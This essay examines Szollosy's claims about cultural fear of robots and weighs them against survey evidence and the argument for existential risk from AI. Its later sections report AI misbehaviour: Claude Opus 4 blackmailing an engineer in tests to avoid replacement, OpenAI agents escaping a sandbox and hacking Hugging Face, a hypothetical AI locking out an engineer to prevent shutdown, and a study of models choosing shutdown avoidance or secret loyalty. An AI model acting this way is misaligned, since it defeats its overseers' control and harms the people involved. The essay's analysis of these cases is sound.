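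Szollosy's view of human nature would probably change little in most of the rules. A manufacturer can compensate someone for a crushed hand whatever anyone believes about it. The exception is the rule on vulnerable users. Boden and colleagues wanted these users to be able to "lift the curtain" and see the machine, but an elderly woman may know that her robot pet feels nothing and be fond of it anyway. Someone who shares Szollosy's view could say that the rule was written for people who are either deceived or rational, and so doesn't account for her.

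Szollosy also disagreed with the drafters about how to deal with the press. They had promised to contact journalists who got robots wrong, and expected "a quiet and simple word" to correct most mistakes. Prescott and Szollosy were much less hopeful in *Ethical principles of robotics* (2017), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the rules. They wrote that a blogger with enough followers could now influence the public more than a Nobel laureate. They added that opponents of genetically modified food had turned people against it with far less help from films, novels and video games than opponents of robots already had. In their view, anyone trying to rewrite the Frankenstein story was "already playing a game of catch-up".

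The same editorial welcomed governments' interest in robots and called the European initiative "an important milestone". A few months later, Szollosy told the panel that the initiative was feeding public fear. He could consistently welcome lawmakers' attention to the subject and regret how they had handled it, but his 2021 essay included only the criticism.

### What does the fear cost?

Szollosy says little about the harm these fears do, but he gives two examples. At the 2017 panel, he argued that cultural anxieties about robots reduce the good that social robots could do in education and care. In his centenary essay, he described the robot as a threat that makes workers accept zero-hours contracts.

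Critics of AI hype argue more or less outright that people who are busy worrying about Terminators overlook insecure work and the companies behind it. Szollosy's two statements support this claim only by inference. It would fit his view that the company is the real villain and his warning against letting fictional robots dictate how people plan the future. But his remark about zero-hours contracts points the other way, since a worker whose boss threatens to replace her with a robot is likely to be thinking hard about her contract.

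A 2012 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission provides some evidence on care and education. It asked more than 26,000 people in the EU about robots, and about 70% had a positive view of them. Yet 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, and 34% wanted to ban them from education. Resistance was therefore strong in the two fields Szollosy mentions, but it did not come from a general dread of robots. If the Terminator had frightened these people, they should also have objected to robots in factories and in space. They seem to have been protecting human contact, which fits Szollosy's deeper theme of dehumanisation better than his complaint about misleading films. This also matches the later finding of Dong, Conway and colleagues that fear centres on roles people want humans to fill.

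### Do films make people afraid?

Writers on AI often assume that these stories have distorted press coverage, policy and public opinion. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2024) links films such as *I, Robot* to "mass hysteria", and gives as an example the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two of the paper's three authors worked for Holistic AI, a company that helps businesses manage the risks of AI. The signatures are evidence that people wanted a pause, but they don't show whether films had influenced them.

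Nevejans suggests a comparison that could be more informative. She writes that people in the Far East do not share the Western fear of robots, because Japanese readers grew up with Astro Boy, the heroic robot of a post-war comic, and because in Shinto a robot has a soul like everything else. Szollosy would have good evidence that stories matter if people raised on friendlier ones were less afraid but otherwise similar. But Nevejans gives no figures for attitudes in either region, and Japan differs from Europe in many other ways, including its experience of industrial robots.

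Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing the claim in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018), a survey experiment on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. Szollosy's claim depends on a link like this, but people choose which films to watch, so some may have already held their opinions before watching. Opposing autonomous weapons also does not show that someone has been misled, because many lawyers and roboticists who know the machines well oppose them too.

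*"Scary Robots"* (2019), a survey of the British public by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, gives a better idea of how far the public confuses robots with AI. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample what AI was, and showed them four hopeful and four fearful stories about its future. While 42% gave a plausible definition, a quarter thought AI meant robots, so Szollosy's idea that the popular imagination does not separate the two is true of a large minority. Only two of the eight stories, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. Because the researchers supplied the stories, the results show how people respond to such ideas, not where they first met them. Respondents also felt they had no control over AI, and some blamed the power of governments and corporations, so they already saw that, as Szollosy argues, there might be a company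 behind the robot.

More recent polling suggests that killer robots are not people's main worry about AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% expected AI to make people worse and 5% expected it to make them better. These are fears of losing something human, much like the ones Szollosy finds in *R.U.R.* They support his reading of the anxiety but count against his claim that the public is afraid of fictional machines, since respondents were answering questions about technology that many of them use.

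### Does one fear crowd out another?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits, and then asked how much different risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

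Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simplest form of displacement, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on the wrong thing. But they tested news headlines about risk, not fiction, and a few headlines are little exposure compared with a lifetime of robot films. People can also tick "very concerned" beside any number of risks, while editors and legislators have to choose because front-page space and committee time are limited. An experiment on individual readers could miss displacement in those choices.

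The European Parliament is one place to look for distortion of policy. SCL reported that the majority refused to include Delvaux's concerns about the effect of robots on the workforce. That slightly overstates what happened, because MEPs still asked the Commission to monitor job losses and warned that robotics could concentrate wealth in few hands. But they dropped the basic income and her prediction that robots might take over a large part of human work. Fear of a robot uprising does not seem to have pushed jobs off the agenda, since MEPs also cut the passage about the survival of the species.

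## Does his argument answer the case for existential risk from AI?

Szollosy goes further than the MEPs who dropped the warning about human survival and denies that robots could ever threaten it. In his centenary essay, as reprinted by Engineers Ireland, he writes that robots will certainly never discover that they are superior to people and exterminate them. He argues that doing so "simply isn't ever going to be part of their programming", and that robots would never suffer from the anxiety and irrational hatred that drive people to genocide. He adds that real robots have no desire to dominate anyone and are nowhere near being able to understand such a desire.

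Szollosy was writing for general readers on the anniversary of a play, and he spends only a few sentences on the point. He was surely right about the hospital and factory robots of 2021. But by saying "ever" and "never", he also makes predictions about future machines, including AI, which he counts as a kind of robot.

### An argument without hatred

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most researchers who think AI poses one don't expect a robot to wake up and hate anybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly like this:

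1. Companies build a system that plans and acts better than people do in most kinds of work.
2. The developers fail to give it exactly the aim they want. They may forget to mention something, or they may train it to raise a score that only roughly tracks what they care about.
3. Whatever the system aims at, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same aim and has more money, computers and energy. A system that plans well will therefore tend to seek these things.
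4. People who try to correct the system or switch it off are now in its way, and so are people who need the same resources.
5. If the system is capable enough, people lose this contest and cannot undo the result.

Suppose an electricity company tells such a system to prevent any interruption to the supply. An engineer notices it doing something odd and decides to shut it down for a day. A shutdown might cause an interruption, so the system changes her password. It doesn't need to resent her or be conscious to do this.

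Michael K. Cohen, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, thinks competition is unavoidable in a world with finite resources. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2022), he said that anyone competing with "something capable of outfoxing you at every turn" shouldn't expect to win. He also called an existential catastrophe likely, but only under the conditions the paper identified, and much of the disagreement is about whether real systems will meet them. A critic can doubt that a trained system will pursue one aim for months. Developers might also catch odd behaviour in weaker systems and learn to correct it before they build stronger ones.

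These doubts lower the estimated risk but don't necessarily make it negligible. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, observes that risk modelers look for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring or preventing, whether or not they are inevitable. So a critic can dismiss the argument only by showing that at least one of its steps is very unlikely.

Szollosy's two reasons don't answer the case for existential risk from AI. None of its five steps involves hatred, so the fact that machines lack it is not reassuring. His remark about programming assumes that a machine will do only what somebody meant it to do, but the argument starts from developers failing to specify what they mean. The electricity system, for example, locks out an engineer even though nobody programmed it to do so.

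Szollosy's reassurance doesn't fit his own account of robot monsters. In 2016, he wrote that they are more frightening because they kill without hatred. If that is what frightens people about the Terminator, it is strange to reassure them, as he did five years later, by pointing out that real robots cannot hate.

### The remark about robot soldiers

Szollosy had come close to the existential-risk argument in that same paper. His source for the remark that two-legged robot soldiers would be inefficient killers is *Smarter Than Us* (2014) by Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI. Its publisher was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president and founder have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the science writer Philip Ball notes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026).

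In Szollosy's account, Armstrong supposes that a superior AI has set out to kill everyone, and criticises only its choice of soldiers. Szollosy took the remark as a clue to what film robots represent. Someone worried about AI could infer that a real attack would look nothing like the films, and that people watching for Terminators might not notice it. The two conclusions are compatible. Armstrong's point is a good reason to stop picturing the danger as a metal skeleton with a gun, but not to think the danger has gone.

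### Explaining a fear and refuting it

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A man may fear sharks only because he saw *Jaws*, but that doesn't show that there is no shark in the water.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief is treated as evidence. If the man would be just as frightened on a beach with no sharks, his fear is not evidence of sharks. Similarly, if Szollosy's history shows that people who grew up with *Frankenstein* would fear AI however safe it was, their fear is not evidence that AI is dangerous. But Bostrom wasn't offering anyone's fear as evidence, and the films he has seen don't affect whether his premises are true.

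Szollosy never claims that AI is safe because people project their own violence onto it, which would be a fallacy. He gives his points about programming and hatred as separate reasons. But within a few lines he goes from calling imagined robots projections to promising that real ones won't turn on us, so a reader could easily think the first claim proves the second.

Szollosy could give a better reply, that myths can bias people's sense of which dangers are plausible and what they would look like, even if they can't refute an argument. Someone who has seen a dozen films about machines taking over the world may accept all five steps too quickly, because together they make a familiar plot. Szollosy himself warned that the more fantastical an anxiety is, the more firmly it often takes hold. Journalists still encourage the association. In an article about the warnings of September 2026, TheWrap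 remarked that *Terminator 2* "called it back in 1991". A legislator who pictures a robot revolt could overlook a danger with no famous villain, such as people gradually handing over decisions to software that nobody can check.

This is a good reason to examine each step slowly, but not to expect a reassuring answer, because a famous story can also make a real danger sound silly. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to present problems. Sometimes people do present science fiction as science. But Szollosy opens his essay by telling readers that they will have heard this story before, and readers who have may stop listening when a researcher describes something that merely resembles it.

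### What nobody programmed

Szollosy's remark about programming fits a robotic factory arm, which follows instructions that an engineer wrote. For chatbots and AI agents, programmers instead write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text well. Further training rewards the kinds of answer that the developers prefer. Nobody writes code that specifies what the model should do when it receives information that a newer model will replace it.

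Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested that situation in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its testers gave the model a role in an invented company, where it could learn that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in most of these tests. Anthropic later said it had seen similar behaviour in other companies' models, according to Euronews (2026).

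In the second case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a real website where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) described this as something that would be a crime if a human had been involved.

Neither company intended its AI to commit blackmail or break into computer systems. These cases show that a machine can do harm nobody designed it to do, so Szollosy's "part of their programming" is a poor guarantee. They fall far short of showing that AI will destroy humanity. No one has reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to seize power. Anthropic's testers had left Claude only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail, and the company reported that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when they were available.

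It isn't clear that Claude was trying to survive in any interesting sense. A simpler reading, given in The Next Web (2026), is that Claude had learned from many stories how a cornered AI behaves and, when the test put it in that position, wrote what would come next in such a story.

### Robots that have read the stories

Anthropic's own explanation is similar. In May 2026 it traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), its researchers thought the model had most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* relays the company's statement that earlier models had sometimes used blackmail in up to 96% of tests, while models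 from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never did. The company found that it helped to train models on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, together with documents about Claude's "constitution", its written account of how Claude should behave.

The success of the cure doesn't prove the diagnosis, because a treatment can work without removing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and varied only what the models read about AI. One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text from which the researchers had filtered most discussion of AI, as well as hostile depictions of characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added invented news articles, research papers, science fiction, film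 plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The harmful options were actions such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which Bostrom had argued would serve many different aims. The researchers had written documents to match only some of the questions, so that they could see whether any effect spread to the rest.

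| What the model read | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So what people write about AI does affect how a model answers. But the bad examples had a small effect, which did not spread to the other questions. After all four models had the same further training in following instructions and being safe, the one trained on extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for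 the ordinary model.

The models were small and chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting as an agent on the internet. It is also unclear from the results how much of the harm came from fiction, because the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with stories about AI villains. Writing about AI includes technical papers in which safety researchers describe how a system might deceive its makers, so people who warn about AI may be contributing a little to the behaviour they warn about.

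Developers now train real machines on text that includes stories about the robots of our nightmares, which is awkward for Szollosy's claim that those robots "have no relation to the robots in the real world". He might be more pleased than embarrassed by this, because *R.U.R.* anticipates it. When Alquist asks why the robots killed everyone, one of them tells him, "Read history! Read people's books!" If people put their own violence into stories about machines and then train machines on those stories, scholars who study them have something to offer engineers. Szollosy once advised roboticists to find a good story to tell the public, and it may also be worth training machines on good stories.

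If Claude was imitating fictional villains, its blackmail is weak evidence for the existential-risk argument's claim that capable systems seek self-preservation as a means to their ends, and training on better stories might stop the behavior. But a system that has worked out that it can't finish a task once switched off has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever fiction it was trained on. The blackmail tests don't establish which explanation is correct, and the engineer would have faced the same threat under either.

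### Company interests or old myths

Critics of AI hype also say that talk of catastrophe is inflated, but they usually blame company interests or bad forecasting. The linguist Emily Bender sees the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who agreed in 1953 to answer the science on smoking by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies overwhelm the public with possible future dangers rather than spreading doubt about a present one, as the cigarette makers did. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith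 Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff make a related argument that the takeover story diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power.

Other critics dispute the predictions themselves. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Szollosy's own university, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Sharkey's objection is the right kind, because evidence could answer it. Ball's is less reassuring, because forecasters with a poor record may underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

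Despite his use of Freud, Szollosy resembles the critics of company interests in treating the corporation as the villain. But he thinks the fear is two centuries old, while they think companies are producing it now. Ball combines these views, arguing that the AI industry has been "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives" about intelligent machines. That seems plausible, since a company can exploit a fear it didn't invent.

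Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, objects that company interest cannot explain who is worried, because several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These researchers could all be wrong, but their answers suggest that marketing is an incomplete explanation for the fear. The survey is not evidence against Szollosy's explanation, because academics are exposed to stories about robots too.

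People can also be suspicious of the companies without disbelieving in the risk. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that the public, who pay for AI and keep it running, should demand more than a promise of growth from companies that call their own products an existential risk. People can make that demand without first deciding whether the companies are right about the risk.

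### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some people took this for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

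Szollosy's account of tabloid fear doesn't fit these researchers well. He describes people who know robots from films and headlines, whereas Hubinger works for a company that builds the systems and Hinton won a Nobel prize for helping to develop the technology. Hubinger worries that nobody has a plan for control, which is a claim about engineering. The 10% figure is a personal judgement, and readers may reasonably distrust its precision, but to dispute it they would have to argue about the prospects for control.

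His account might fit the audience better. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and presumably few of them have read Bostrom. But to explain why this warning had spread further than earlier ones, Fortune pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and growing concern about data centres and jobs. Szollosy could reply that people understood the attack through films they had seen, and perhaps they did, but this time they were reacting to a real break-in.

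Coxon mainly criticized companies, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The managers in *R.U.R.* behave much the same way when they respond to a robot revolt by planning to make more robots. Szollosy blames the company more than its robots, so he could have taken Coxon's warning seriously without believing that a robot would ever hate anyone.
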